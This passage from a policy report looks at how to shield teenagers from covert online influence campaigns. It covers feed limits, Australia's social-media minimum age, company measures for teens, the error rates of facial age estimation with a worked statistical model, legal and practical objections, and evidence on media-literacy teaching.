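| Ban on targeted advertising | Commercial manipulation | No precise paid targeting, but no effect on unpaid posts |
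| Duties on companion chatbots | Dependence and self-harm | Almost none, because a fake persona on a social network does not present itself as a companion |

Feed limits would help the most, because a feed of followed accounts contains no recommended posts from strangers. But New York's definition would still allow a list of the day's most popular posts, since such a list uses no information about the user. A platform that replaced its teenage feed with this kind of list would comply with the law but might make astroturfing easier, because fake accounts can manipulate the list more easily than a personalised feed.

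Australia's minimum age for social media has probably done very little so far to reduce children's exposure to covert campaigns. If that exposure fell in line with children's use of the restricted platforms, it fell by about 5 per cent. The digital duty of care that Parliament passed in late 2026 may do more. From November 2027, it will let users turn off algorithmic feeds and require services to shield children from content that glorifies extremism, though the 15-year-olds AAP interviewed for The Queenslander's article said they would probably leave the algorithm on.

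### What companies have done

Companies have introduced some measures before the law required them. In September 2024, Instagram began moving teenagers into Teen Accounts, which are private by default and limit who can message the user. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings. In a 2025 report, the former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar and several child-safety groups tested 47 of Instagram's safety tools for teenagers and judged that 30 were missing or ineffective. Meta disputed the findings.

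Character.AI, a companion service facing lawsuits over harm to teenagers, barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025. Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January 2026 while it built a new version. The same month, OpenAI began to predict which ChatGPT users are under 18 from signals such as the account's age and the hours it is active. If the prediction is uncertain, the user gets the more restricted version, and adults can correct a mistake by proving their age.

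A ban on companion chats is easier to enforce than a duty to make them safe, but it may send teenagers to general-purpose chatbots or smaller services. Australia's minimum age for social media doesn't seem to have pushed children towards chatbots. Engadget's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* reports no statistically significant change in children's use of AI chatbots after three months.

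### How age assurance works and how often it fails

Age assurance means any method of establishing or estimating a user's age. The weakest method is to ask for a date of birth, which Euronews (2026) calls ineffective. Platforms can also infer age from behaviour, as OpenAI does, or estimate it from a photo of the user's face. Checking an identity document is more accurate if the document belongs to the user. One 15-year-old told AAP that she got back into Instagram by scanning her 53-year-old mother's ID.

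The check failed to identify her as a minor, so the platform probably now treats her as an adult. She may lose the private settings, message limits and advertising rules that a teenager would get. A minimum age that is easy to evade can therefore leave a child with less protection than before.

A newer method separates the age check from the platform. According to Shepparton News, the EU's app has users upload a passport or identity card, then proves to a website that they are old enough without revealing who they are. App stores may offer another way to check ages. Google is adding age checks to Google Play, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Key developments show eSafety’s holistic approach is working*, and a Californian law will require operating systems to pass a user's age bracket to apps from 2027.

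Estimates from faces are least reliable close to the age limit, which is exactly where the law needs them. Yoti, a British company whose technology Instagram has used, reports an average error of about 1.1 years for 13- to 17-year-olds. Suppose that the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age. Their standard deviation is then

σ = 1.1 × √(π / 2) ≈ 1.38 years

and the chance that someone of age *a* passes a check set at *T* years is

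P(pass) = 1 − Φ((*T* − *a*) / σ)

where Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given point. The table takes 1,000 people aged 15 and 1,000 aged 17, each halfway to their next birthday. By law, the first group should fail and the second should pass.

| Estimated age needed to pass | 15-year-olds who pass | 17-year-olds blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | about 640 | about 35 |
| 16 | about 360 | about 140 |
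| 17 | about 140 | about 360 |
| 18 | about 35 | about 640 |

No pass mark keeps both errors low, wrongly blocking people aged 16 or over and wrongly admitting younger ones. Australia's Age Assurance Technology Trial (2025) reported that facial estimation wrongly put 2.6 per cent of 17-year-olds and 8.5 per cent of 16-year-olds under 16. In this model, blocking only 2.6 per cent of 17-year-olds requires a pass mark of about 14.8 years, which would let through roughly 69 per cent of 15-year-olds. The real distribution of errors will differ somewhat, but one low error rate is still little evidence that a system works well unless the company also publishes the other.

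Platforms can reduce both kinds of error by asking for a document when a user's estimated age is close to the limit. Checking everybody helps even more. If a platform checks only half of its 15-year-olds and 36 per cent of those pass, 68 per cent keep their accounts. Switching to a test that only 14 per cent pass would lower that share to 57 per cent, while applying the original test to everyone would lower it to 36 per cent. Only 60 of the 136 teenagers in the *JAMA Pediatrics* study had received an age request from any platform.

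### Objections and replies

Age checks require adults to prove their age too, and the records attract thieves. In October 2025, Discord, a chat service, said that hackers had obtained about 70,000 users' identity photos from a contractor that handled age appeals. A lobbyist for technology companies told Reuters that the KIDS Act would create a similar target by linking children's data to their parents'. Anonymous proofs of age avoid much of this risk because platforms never receive users' identity documents. But a parent who manages a mini account must still somehow prove that the child is theirs.

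Free-speech objections have had mixed success in court. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that minors have free-speech rights and struck down a California ban on selling them violent video games. In 2025 it upheld age checks for pornography sites, but on the grounds that minors have no right to that material. Most speech on social media is lawful, so a minimum age is harder to defend. A limit on feeds is more likely to survive a challenge because teenagers can still look up any post.

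The strongest practical objection to minimum ages is evasion. In Australia, the share of children using Pinterest rose from 16.6 to 21.8 per cent, and the share using Kick, a livestreaming site, rose from 0.2 to 1.1 per cent. Parents also became less aware of what their children were doing. If children move to services with fewer moderators, influence operators may find them easier to reach. Supporters can point out that the share of children who thought most of their peers used social media fell by 11 percentage points, and that fewer parents felt pressure to allow it. A rule that changes what families consider normal could work slowly even if many children evade it at first.

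Some teenagers depend on online contact, such as gay teenagers in hostile towns or disabled teenagers who rarely leave home. Most Australian children surveyed (65.4 per cent) said that the rule had not affected them, and only a small proportion described feeling less connected. The overall results are reassuring, but they don't show how these more isolated teenagers fared. The survey included too few transgender and gender-diverse children to analyse reliably, and the commissioner has yet to compare children with disabilities to others. Messaging apps remain legal and help teenagers keep the friends they have, but they are a poor way to find new ones.

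### Teaching media literacy

Teaching children to judge sources avoids most of these objections, and good evidence suggests that it can work. Professional fact-checkers leave an unfamiliar page to see what others say about it, a habit called lateral reading. Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2022) tested six lessons in lateral reading with 499 American high school students. Students who took the lessons improved more at judging websites than those in ordinary classes.

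A much larger experiment took place in Bihar, one of India's poorest states. For *Countering Misinformation Early* (2025), Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues randomly assigned more than 13,000 teenagers in 583 villages to media-literacy classes or English lessons. After four sessions over 14 weeks, the media-literacy students were better at telling true health claims from false ones. The improvement lasted at least four months and extended to political claims, which the classes had not focused on. The students' parents also became better at judging which claims were true.

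Results from a motivated classroom may not carry over to students' own phone use, when nobody has asked them to check anything. Lateral reading would have exposed the Russian ballot video in a minute or two, but it would do much less against the consultancy's forty invented residents, because their complaint about the hospital may be accurate.

Schools could teach pupils to ask who gains from a message, and to treat a crowd of strangers as weak evidence of public opinion. Teachers need similar training. In Peru, the operators deceived the adults who ran the schools, and a phone call to the education authority would have stopped them.
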